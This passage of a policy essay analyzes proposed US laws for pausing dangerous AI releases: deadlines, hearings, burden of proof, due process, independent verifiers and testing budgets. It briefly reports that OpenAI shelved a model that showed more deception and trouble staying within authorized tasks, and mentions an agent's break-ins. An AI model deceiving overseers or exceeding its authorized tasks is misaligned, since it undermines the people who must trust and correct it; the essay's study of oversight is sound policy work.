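| April 10 | 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide, if the request arrived on March 11 |
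| April 15 | 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 14 | 135 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| October 12 | 225 | The first renewal lapses |

A developer can speed this up by requesting a hearing early, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that comes before day 45. A developer who requests a hearing on March 2 should have a decision by April 1, and the Secretary would then have to issue a final order by April 8 or let the pause end.

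The developer can also apply at any time to have the order rescinded, for example after installing a new safeguard, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. After a refusal, the Secretary can summarily reject another application unless it rests largely on new facts.

The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill provides a hearing only for provisional orders. In the second year of a pause, a developer would have to sue or apply for rescission to contest the pause, even though it has much more reason to want a hearing by then than it had in the first month.

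### Forty-five days without a judge

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, which can take up to 45 days. Once the developer sues, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can, but it has no deadline for ruling, and the order normally stays in force in the meantime. If the judge took three months to rule, the first final order would be about to expire.

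The Secretary can issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are "materially different". Two orders in a row could keep a model out of use for 90 days with no access to a court. If a provisional order lapses without a final order, the text seems to give courts no opportunity to review it at all. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue during a single 45-day order.

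Constitutional claims are an exception. A developer may ask a court at any time to rule that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. This exception clearly covers an argument that Congress could not give the Secretary this power. It might also cover a complaint that a particular order violated the developer's rights, but it does not cover an argument that the Secretary misread a test result.

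A developer that ignored the order for 45 days, planning to defend itself later, could be fined up to $450 million for a single continuing violation, and willful violators could go to prison. The developer also could not argue in the penalty case that a final order had been unlawful. *Delayed Judicial Review* (2019), an article on laws that postpone challenges to government orders, examines how severe the punishment is and whether someone can comply with an order and still contest it in court. The FRONTIER Act's penalties are severe, but a developer can usually comply and sue afterwards, though this is doubtful when the order lapses before anyone can sue.

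In 2012, the Supreme Court heard a similar complaint from the Sacketts, an Idaho couple whom the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered to undo building work on their land. The government wanted them to wait for it to sue before they could challenge the order, while their possible fines grew by up to $75,000 a day. The Court let them sue immediately, but only because the Clean Water Act did not forbid it. The FRONTIER Act expressly forbids such early suits, so a developer would need a constitutional argument.

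The sponsors' choice has some logic, because a judge who knows little about AI might suspend an urgent order before officials have assembled their evidence. But a quick check can leave most of the argument for later, as already happens in aviation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act's shorter clock

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, also still a bill, a company has 48 hours, including weekends, to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The Secretary has five days to reply, and the request counts as refused if there is no reply by then. The order stays in force throughout.

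Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for the Secretary's reply. The company could therefore go to court on the first day, which is much better for it than the FRONTIER Act's 45-day wait.

The rest of the bill's procedure is worse, because it sets no expiry date, no conditions for ending the order and no burden of proof. An order would therefore be a ban, even if everyone expected it to be short. The bill requires a restriction to be "proportionate" to the incident, so the company could argue that one has gone on too long. But if the company fixes the fault on day 61, both of its deadlines will have passed. It can still ask the Secretary to lift the order, though the Secretary has no duty to reply.

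The 48-hour and five-day limits match a procedure in aviation. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate immediately, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency. Under the rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, a law judge must decide within five days, on written arguments and without a hearing. The board, a separate agency, can suspend the order's immediate effect and must finish the full appeal within 60 days. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the official who issued the order reviews it and can reject the company's request by taking no action.

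### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the side that carries it then loses. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary carries the burden at the hearing and must give the developer all the information behind the order. This disclosure requirement has no exception for classified material, so the Secretary might have to choose between exposing an intelligence source and not using the evidence.

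In court, the burden shifts to the developer. The judge may set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The bill doesn't specify who must prove that the danger has gone when a developer applies to have an order rescinded.

The oversight body should carry the burden of proof at first, because it wants to stop something that is otherwise legal. Without that burden, it could order a pause on suspicion alone and wait. Once the body has proved a specific danger, the developer should have to show that its fix works, since the developer has the model, the engineers and the test records. In the earlier case of the model that could attack water pumps, officials would have to prove that the model had this ability, and the developer would then have to prove that its filter blocked it. At each renewal, the body should again have to show that a danger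 remains. Otherwise, the developer could spend years disproving new worries.

Lawmakers should also be careful about what they require the body to prove. "More likely than not" is a reasonable standard for a fact, such as whether testers got past a filter, but a bad one for the catastrophe itself. In the earlier invented example, a three-month pause was justified once the chance of danger exceeded 4.8%. An official in that case should have to show that the chance is probably above 4.8%, not that disaster is probable.

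All these rules constrain officials who act, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that nothing in the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to respond to a warning. Because nobody can contest a failure to issue an order, the procedure protects against wrongful pauses, which developers can contest, much better than against missed dangers. Requiring a recorded decision on each referral from a private assessor, as suggested earlier for new releases, would reduce this imbalance.

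### Reasons and exit conditions

A FRONTIER Act order must identify the model, describe what makes it dangerous, and state the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. A final order must also include the Secretary's written finding and the principal reasons for it. The Secretary must publish final orders, with sensitive details removed, but not provisional ones. Customers could therefore know that a model had become unavailable but be unable to read the reasons for up to 45 days.

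A judge will also examine those reasons. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI, takes its main test from a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. Under this test, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to count as expert judgment. In that case, regulators had dropped a rule requiring either airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Court sent the decision back, partly because the regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone.

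If the Secretary shut down a whole model without explaining why a narrower order, such as disabling one skill, would not be enough, a judge could reject the shutdown even if the danger was real. The order should also address the evidence against a pause. If three tests found nothing and a fourth found something alarming, the order should explain why the fourth deserves more weight.

An exit condition has to specify what the developer must do to end the pause. A condition such as "until the Secretary is satisfied that the model is safe" does not do this. For the pump model, a usable condition might be that outside testers fail to get past the filter in 3,000 attempts and an inspector confirms that the filter covers every channel. No successes in 3,000 independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. The figure is rough because good attackers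 learn from their failures, as the testers should be free to do, so the attempts would not be fully independent.

If officials set the conditions for ending a pause when it begins, they can't add new ones whenever the developer gets close to meeting them, but they also have to set them when they know least. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions, even if testers have since found another danger. The Secretary would then need a new provisional order. This is awkward but probably right, since the developer should get a hearing on the new accusation.

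Cautious officials may set conditions that nobody can meet, so the hearing should cover the conditions as well as the danger. The Secretary must also rescind an order that is no longer needed, so a developer that solves the problem in a way nobody foresaw doesn't have to meet the original conditions.

### When the body is late

Under the FRONTIER Act, the provisional order lapses if the Secretary has not decided the hearing by day 45, because the Secretary can't issue a final order while a hearing request is undecided. The developer can then release the model. Under the Kill Switch Act, the order continues even if the reply is late.

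Ending the pause is the better default because it puts pressure on the people who control the timetable. But a dangerous model could then return because a hearing officer was ill. As a compromise, a full pause that passes its deadline without a decision could become a narrower order that lapses after 30 days. The model might return to vetted customers, for example, but not to the public. In the earlier invented example, such an order was justified at any chance of danger above 0.6%.

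The FRONTIER Act is less strict about requests to rescind an order. The Secretary has 14 days to answer, but without an answer, the order continues until it expires. Congress could make silence count as agreement when an outside tester has certified that the developer met the exit conditions.

### When testing takes longer than the pause

A deadline can force officials to decide before the evidence is ready. In the earlier queue example, evaluators needed six weeks to test a model. If they started on the day of a provisional order, they would finish on day 42, three days before the order lapsed. But a developer who requested a hearing on day 1 would be due a decision by day 31, eleven days before the results.

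The Secretary could let the order lapse and the model return before testing is finished, or issue a final order on evidence that would not normally justify one. A nervous official will choose the final order, which lasts 90 days. A short time limit can therefore lead to a longer pause than the tests needed. Renewal does not help, because it requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and unfinished tests do not establish that risk.

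Developers can also benefit from stalling. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for giving officials no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. Officials can require an extra assessment of the largest developers, but a smaller one could answer questions slowly for 45 days and wait for the order to lapse. The Kill Switch Act does include subpoena power. Either bill would work better if it stopped the clock whenever a developer refused to give evaluators something they needed.

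Nobody has published good figures on how long these tests take. The White House cut the period for its voluntary reviews from 90 days to 30, but Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* presents this as a move to lighter oversight, so it isn't evidence that testers need only 30 days.

The law could allow one extension for a named test with a completion date, rather than lengthen every deadline and needlessly delay developers whose cases are simple. In the earlier example, the test was worth $115 million per model, and holding a safe model for two weeks to run it cost $20 million. At that rate, the wait would cost more than the test was worth after about twelve weeks, which suggests how long the extension might be. By then, the body should have to make its case with the evidence it has or allow a limited release.

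### What American courts would require

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much process is required by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest at stake, the chance of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those procedures.

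Mark and Scher think a court is unlikely to recognize a developer's interest in a model that does not exist yet, although it might give some weight to money already spent. The developer has a stronger case if the model is already on sale. Mark and Scher compare that situation with *Bell v. Burson* (1971), which concerned a Georgia law that suspended uninsured drivers' licenses after an accident unless the drivers put up money to cover possible claims. The Supreme Court held that the state must give drivers a hearing on whether they might be liable before suspending their licenses.

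In an emergency, the hearing can come after the pause. The Court has let officials seize spoiled food before a hearing, and Mark and Scher expect judges to allow the same for a dangerous model. But the later hearing must come soon. In 1979, the Court ruled on the case of a New York racehorse trainer suspended for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. It accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but found a due process violation because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. In 1988, it accepted a law under which a suspended bank president might wait 90 days for a decision, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him.

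The FRONTIER Act's 40 days compares well with 90, but the Act doesn't require an independent body to review the evidence before the order takes effect. The Kill Switch Act is more open to objection because it guarantees the company a written petition but no hearing on the order.

Officials also should not count on judges to defer to them in an emergency. In *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration*, LeClercq (2022) notes that scholars and policymakers assumed judges would defer until the Supreme Court blocked the Biden administration's workplace vaccine and masking rules in January 2022. That dispute was about whether Congress had given the agency that power, which an explicit statute would largely settle for AI. But since a 2024 ruling, judges no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means, so a court would ultimately decide how close an "imminent" risk must be.

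The hardest legal question is whether a pause restricts speech. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech in advance, is unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore exhibitor had been convicted of showing a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the law lacked safeguards. Under the ruling, censors bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected. They must approve it or go to court within a short, fixed time, and the court must decide promptly.

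Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They doubt that it protects the weights, which instruct a machine and convey no ideas to a reader. The Supreme Court has not settled any of this. In their view, a licensing rule for releases would be lawful if it set clear standards, required quick decisions, allowed access to a court and put the burden on the government. An outright moratorium would be riskier because it might count as a classic prior restraint, like the government's attempt to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Officials would then have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

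A court's review would depend largely on why the officials acted. Stopping an agent's break-ins restricts conduct, but an order against a model that explains how to grow a pathogen depends on what the text means, so a court might require a compelling reason and a narrow restriction. Mark and Scher believe the government could meet that standard. They cite a 2010 decision that upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. The precedent helps the government but applies imperfectly, because those groups were already on a list of terrorists, and nearly all of a model's users are not.

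If a court did apply *Freedman* to a pause, the 45 days without a judge would be the FRONTIER Act's weakest point. In 1971, the Supreme Court upheld customs seizures of obscene imports only by reading deadlines into the law. The government had to go to court within 14 days, and the court had to decide within 60 days after that. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has to sue instead, and it can't do so until the 45 days are over.

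Congress could fix this fairly easily by copying the procedure used in aviation. An independent judge could decide in the first week whether the Secretary had reasonable grounds for the provisional order, reviewing secret evidence in private if necessary. The order would stay in force unless the judge found no such grounds. The full argument about the tests could wait for the hearing.

### Paying for wrongful pauses

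Even with a perfect procedure, some developers will lose money over models that were safe enough to release. Neither bill would compensate them.

By contrast, a private litigant who wants a preliminary injunction in federal court normally has to post a bond, as the distributor did in the surgical stapler case. The bond compensates the restrained party if the order proves wrongful, and it discourages hasty requests. But the same rule exempts the federal government, so the comparison supports a fairness argument for paying developers but is not a precedent for doing so.

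The Constitution offers them little more. It requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Mark and Scher note that this might apply to money invested in a restricted model, though they do not analyze the question. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A claim over a 45-day pause would usually be weaker.

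The main objection to compensation is that it would make officials timid. In the earlier invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. On average, a full pause averts $600 million of harm and costs $270 million in delay, so it is well worth ordering. But nine in ten such pauses will turn out to be wrongful. If the body had to pay $300 million for each wrongful pause and nothing for a missed danger, it would pay an average of $270 million per pause, even though pausing was the right decision, and would soon stop ordering pauses.

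Paying from general government funds instead of the body's own budget would remove much of that pressure, though officials would still dislike the bad publicity. The US Department of Agriculture similarly pays farmers for live birds it orders destroyed because of bird flu, partly to encourage them to report sick flocks early. AI developers also learn of many problems first, and might be more willing to report them if a mistaken pause would not ruin their businesses.

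Wrongful pauses are also hard to identify. A workable law could compensate developers only in clear cases, such as when a court sets the order aside or the body misses its own deadline. It should pay nothing to a developer that withheld information or skipped a required test, and should cover documented costs rather than hoped-for profits. Otherwise, a company with a disappointing product might welcome a pause.

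The largest developers can survive 45 days without one model, but a start-up with a month's cash cannot, even if it wins its hearing on day 40. If Congress is willing to compensate only some developers, it should start with the small ones and pay them within days of the ruling.

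## Who should hold the power

Overseeing risky releases involves four jobs: finding out what a model can do, deciding whether that justifies a pause, hearing the developer's appeal, and auditing past decisions to see how often they were right. Giving one person several of these jobs is cheaper and faster, but people are bad at finding their own mistakes. An official who ordered a pause, for example, will not be impartial when hearing the appeal against it.

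In 1974, Congress passed two laws that separated similar jobs. One split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The other made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the Federal Aviation Administration. By contrast, under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would order a pause, choose the officer who hears the developer's objections, and write the twice-yearly report to Congress on pause orders. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would also report every year, but only on the market for private assessors.

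### Six possible decision-makers

The table compares the main bodies that could hold the power to pause a release. "Capture", in the last column, means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The ratings are rough judgments, and several would improve if the body had a bigger budget.

| Decision-maker | Speed | Expertise | Access to secrets | Political independence | Resistance to capture |
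|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet secretary | Hours | Depends on staff | Good | Poor | Mixed, especially at a department that promotes business |
| New office under a Senate-confirmed head | Hours to days | Good if funded | Good | Slightly better | Mixed, since staff may want jobs at developers |
| Commission of five | Days to weeks | Good if funded | Good | Fair | Mixed, though a company must win over three people |
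| Court, when the government applies | Hours for a temporary order, months for a full case | Poor | Fair, with special procedures | Very good | Very good |
| Licensed private verifiers | Days, if already inside the company | Good | Good for company secrets, poor for classified ones | Good | Poor if developers choose and pay them |
| Company safety board | Hours | Very good | Good for its own secrets, poor for classified ones | Good | Very poor |

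A cabinet secretary is well suited to act in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce can read intelligence reports, call in experts from other departments and sign an order the same day. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. However, the President can dismiss a secretary at any time, for any reason. The Commerce Department also exists largely to promote American business, so its head would have to both promote and regulate the industry, a combination of duties that Congress ended at the Atomic Energy Commission.

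Officials could misuse this power for political ends without signing an order. Suppose a chief executive criticizes the President a week before a big release, and someone in the Secretary's office calls to ask about the model's safety tests. The company may drop its criticism, and no court will hear about the call. The FRONTIER Act does protect against more open misuse. Its emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The White House therefore couldn't avoid the hearing by using another law, although it could still give a different reason for the restriction.

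Trahan's November revisions call for a new office under a Senate-confirmed official. That would fix a weakness in the July text, which creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions and lets the Secretary of Commerce fill the post alone. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the President nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. Senators could question a nominee about financial or personal ties to the developers. But the President could still fire the official. A slow confirmation could also leave the post empty for months, so the law should name a deputy who can act in the meantime.

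An independent commission would spread the decision over several people. The usual American design has five members with staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party. A member who thinks a pause is politically motivated can publish a dissent. Five people may also judge better than one. If each has a 70% chance of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because all five would read the same test reports and so tend to make the same mistakes.

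Commissioners are less secure than they used to be. In 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of several independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals, so Congress can't count on a clause that forbids firing commissioners without a good reason. A commission with too many empty seats can't act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022. An AI commission would need a rule that lets its chair issue a provisional order alone, followed by a full vote about a week later.

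Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Federal judges serve for life, so neither a President nor a developer can easily punish them for a ruling. They can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours.

Few judges know much about AI, though, and in the first hours they might hear only from the government. The secret court that authorizes intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The government revised or withdrew some weak applications before the court ruled, but the figure still suggests that judges who hear only one side rarely refuse.

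A court also can't open a case by itself, so someone in government has to decide whether to apply. If officials ignore a warning because the developer is a political ally, no judge will see the evidence. Relying on courts therefore protects developers well against wrongful pauses but does very little about missed dangers.

### How private verifiers would work

The FRONTIER Act would assign much of the fact-finding to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors licensed by the government. This is a version of the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which government sets the goals and private regulators compete to meet them.

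To get a license, an organization must send the Under Secretary a plan that covers its test methods, how it will keep them current, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The rules must require the Under Secretary to revoke the license if the plan was misleading, if the methods become obsolete, or if models that the IVO verified turn out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, an IVO can keep its license by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

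Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an IVO. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but notes that a laboratory could spend well over $10 billion and still be exempt because it had nothing to sell yet. King would extend the requirement to any developer that passes either threshold.

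The developer would have to give the IVO access to its unredacted records, systems and staff. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that.

If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours start at the determination, so an IVO reluctant to make one could study an alarming result for weeks without breaking the rule. Congress could close this gap by requiring IVOs to send a preliminary warning within 72 hours of the first result that would make a competent assessor suspect such a risk.

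Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO would also have to make a judgment that isn't really technical. Testers can estimate how much a model helps an amateur grow a virus, but they aren't trained to decide how large a speedup in drug research would justify a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic. It would be better for IVOs to report on the risk and the safeguards, and for an official who answers to the public to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

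### Who pays the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose its own IVO. Sexton warns that assessors paid by the laboratories could become rubber stamps. The bill forbids developers to make payment depend on the result, but only for a simpler yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflicts of interest and funding to rules the Under Secretary would write later.

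King expects competition to keep IVOs honest, because no developer will want one with a reputation for incompetence and the government can revoke the license of one that does shoddy work. But King also expects developers to avoid IVOs that are slow or expensive. This weakens the argument, because an IVO that spends three extra weeks on a suspicious result will look like both.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tried a different system on about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

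An opinion about whether a model might escape is harder to recheck than a smoke measurement. The payment system would still be easy to apply to AI, with developers paying into a fund and the Under Secretary assigning the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check an earlier one.

The bill would also protect IVOs from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, so a company that lost $2 billion because of a careless assessment could recover nothing from the IVO. Those who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, and the bill excludes from that term anything an IVO did consistently with its obligations and the Under Secretary's rules.

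IVOs get such strong protection because one catastrophe could bankrupt any assessor, and few experts might enter the business without some limit on liability. But an IVO that depends on the developer for its income and doesn't fear lawsuits has only its license and reputation to lose. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability for negligence at a few years of its fees, which would be enough to hurt but not enough to keep everyone out of the business.

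There are few verifiers to regulate for now. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that an independent private market for verification doesn't exist yet, so the government should do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, no developer would need an independent verification organization (IVO) until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. Until then, the largest developers would go without this kind of assessment unless the government did the testing.

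Even a good IVO depends on what the developer shows it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights. But if an employee knew that managers had misled an IVO about a safeguard, that might not count as an incident they could report.

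### OpenAI's safety committee and GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's own managers and directors can act sooner than anyone outside the company. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

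A company can stop a release over problems far too small to justify a legal pause. The findings that led OpenAI to stop its release would probably not, on their own, have amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by stopping, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if stopping meant falling a year behind a rival.

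OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more legal backing than most internal boards. It belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company made several commitments, including that the committee could require safeguards or halt a release even if the model passed the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, directors must consider the nonprofit's mission and not investors' returns.

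Those commitments give the two attorneys general grounds to act if OpenAI breaks them. They don't give outsiders, such as Hugging Face after the July break-in, any right to demand a pause, and they don't require the committee to order one. The committee has explicit authority over releases, but it's less clear whether that extends to internal tests. Management, not the committee, seems to have decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since Jain gave the public explanation.

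A board's formal power can also fail when the board uses it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of those directors lost their seats. According to ARI, the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. A law could still make good use of internal boards by requiring a company to tell the public body within a day whenever managers overrule a safety objection.

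### Why officials lean toward refusal, and what pushes the other way

Officials are easier to blame for allowing a harmful product than for wrongly delaying a good one. When a product they allowed kills people, there are victims, hearings and a signed form showing who approved it, while a wrongful delay leaves no such evidence. They are also more likely to be honored for blocking a harmful product. President John F. Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal in 1962 for keeping thalidomide off the American market, but a reviewer who approves a good drug three months early is unlikely to receive one.

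In the earlier invented example, the break-even formula put the threshold for a full pause at a 4.8% chance of danger. If officials feel all of the harm from a dangerous release but only a tenth of the harm from delay, their personal threshold falls to about 0.5%, and they will order many pauses that do more harm than good.

Lobbying can reverse the bias. If the same officials hear constantly about the harm from delay and feel only a tenth of the possible harm from a release, their threshold rises to about 33%. Developers can afford good lobbyists and can offer a badly paid tester a much better job next year. They can also warn that a pause will help China, an argument that contributed to the delay of Trump's June executive order. The warning is sometimes right, but before giving it much weight, officials should ask how far behind China is and how long the pause would last.

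Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether people already have the product. Before a release, few customers know what they are missing, so refusal is the safe choice for an official's career. After a release, customers, employees and investors know what they would lose in a pause, and they will call their representatives. Airlines and passengers already relied on the 737 MAX when the Federal Aviation Administration hesitated to ground it. A body with power at both stages could therefore be too strict before release and too lenient afterwards.

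People waiting for a product can also organize if they know who they are. In October 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, which then gave patients earlier access to experimental drugs. Deadlines push reviewers toward approval too. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the agency approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems, although agency staff disputed the data.

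Congress could reduce some of these pressures by raising testers' salaries and barring testers for a year from joining a developer whose model they had judged. A longer ban would deter the people the body most needs, since many of them will come from the industry and expect to go back.

### What regular testing would cost

A secretary or a judge needs good tests to make a good decision. CAISI, the government's main testing unit, has about $15 million a year, which Sexton considers too little for systematic assessment. The essay on the bill's implementing office also describes CAISI as short of resources and talent, and notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano recently left.

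The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 before the FRONTIER Act, would have authorized $100 million a year. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Sexton and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, both want at least $100 million. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the new Under Secretary only 180 days to write the main rules, with no authorized budget or special hiring power.

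A separate Obernolte bill would put the center into law and authorize funding for it. A House panel advanced the bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (House Science Committee, 2026). Authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in another bill.

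The estimate below shows what regular testing would need, using the earlier example of five developers that together finish 26 models a year. If each test takes a team six weeks, three teams could barely keep up, so the estimate allows for four. All the unit costs are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Four test teams | 60 people at $350,000 each, including overheads | $21 million |
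| Computing and hired attackers | $1 million per model | $26 million |
| Laboratory trials with amateurs | Four at $2 million each | $8 million |
| Research on new tests | 40 people at $350,000 each | $14 million |
| Investigators and lawyers | 20 people at $300,000 each | $6 million |
| Secure buildings and networks | One main site | $10 million |
| **Total** | | **$85 million** |

If computing and hired attackers cost $2 million per model instead, the total would be $111 million. So a budget of $100 million is about right for regular testing, while $15 million would pay for about nine of the 26 tests if CAISI did nothing else. The body could save money by giving minor updates a shorter test, but it would need more money if developers released models faster.

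Developers could cover the cost through a fee that Congress sets. If five developers split $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, which is at most about 0.6% of what a company in the FRONTIER Act's top group spends on AI in an average year. The fee should not depend on whether a model passes.

King also wants a better-funded CAISI but would keep it out of regulation. It would supply shared methods, while other officials handled licenses and enforcement. Developers may be more open with a tester who can't punish them, and a scientist who doesn't sign orders has less reason to distort a result. The drawback is that those officials can ignore CAISI's findings, so it should send them to Congress too.

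### The case for giving nobody this power

Castro and Loesel would rely on voluntary testing and let developers decide when to release. The best argument for their position is that even if Congress writes the law for careful officials, vindictive ones could be using it in ten years. Millions of people now use AI models to read, write and argue, so a government that can switch one off has power over public debate. In 1972, President Richard Nixon was taped predicting "damnable" problems for the Washington Post when its television licenses came up for renewal, and some of his associates later challenged the licenses. The Post kept them but spent heavily on the fight.

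Officials will also usually understand a model less well than the people who built it, and a mistake by a single oversight body can affect every developer at once. If each developer decides for itself and one foolishly refuses to release a model, customers can still turn to the others. Misuse of regulatory power is also familiar, whereas no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these bills describe.

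This is a strong argument against a broad power with a vague trigger, but a weaker one against having any power at all, because the government already restricts models without a statute written for that purpose. In June 2026, it used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and, according to ARI, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Sexton describes the status quo as a standing government veto over releases. A developer who gets such a request isn't guaranteed a written reason, an end date or a hearing.

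Leaving every decision to developers also assumes that each of them will notice a danger and be willing to stop despite what it would lose. If one developer goes ahead with a dangerous release, its rivals' good judgment doesn't protect anyone from it. A court also can't make a company pay in full for a catastrophe when the damages exceed what the company is worth.

The critics can fairly object that officials will keep making private phone calls after Congress passes a law, with a legal threat to back them up. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause only partly meets this objection. Congress could also require a public log of every contact in which an official asks a developer to delay a model, with secret details withheld for a fixed time. A company could then cite the log in court to argue that a later pause was retaliation.

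### Dividing the four jobs

CAISI should lead the fact-finding, with IVOs that the government assigns working inside the largest developers. A Senate-confirmed official could then issue a provisional order alone, because a pause that starts too late can be worthless. An independent judge would review that order in the first week. Any pause beyond 45 days would need a majority vote of a five-member commission, since by then there is time to debate it and a mistaken pause does more harm the longer it lasts. Developers could appeal the commission's decision to a federal court, and the Government Accountability Office would audit the whole record, including warnings that led to no order.

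This arrangement involves more people than the FRONTIER Act's, and they could blame one another when something goes wrong. The law can limit that by assigning each step to one person or one vote, with one deadline. If CAISI reports a serious danger and the official hasn't acted within three days, four of the five commissioners should be able to order a provisional pause themselves.

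## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 as a test case

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to force two AI models off the market. With no law for pausing AI releases, officials had no agreed trigger, deadline or hearing. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI delayed another model at the White House's request.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

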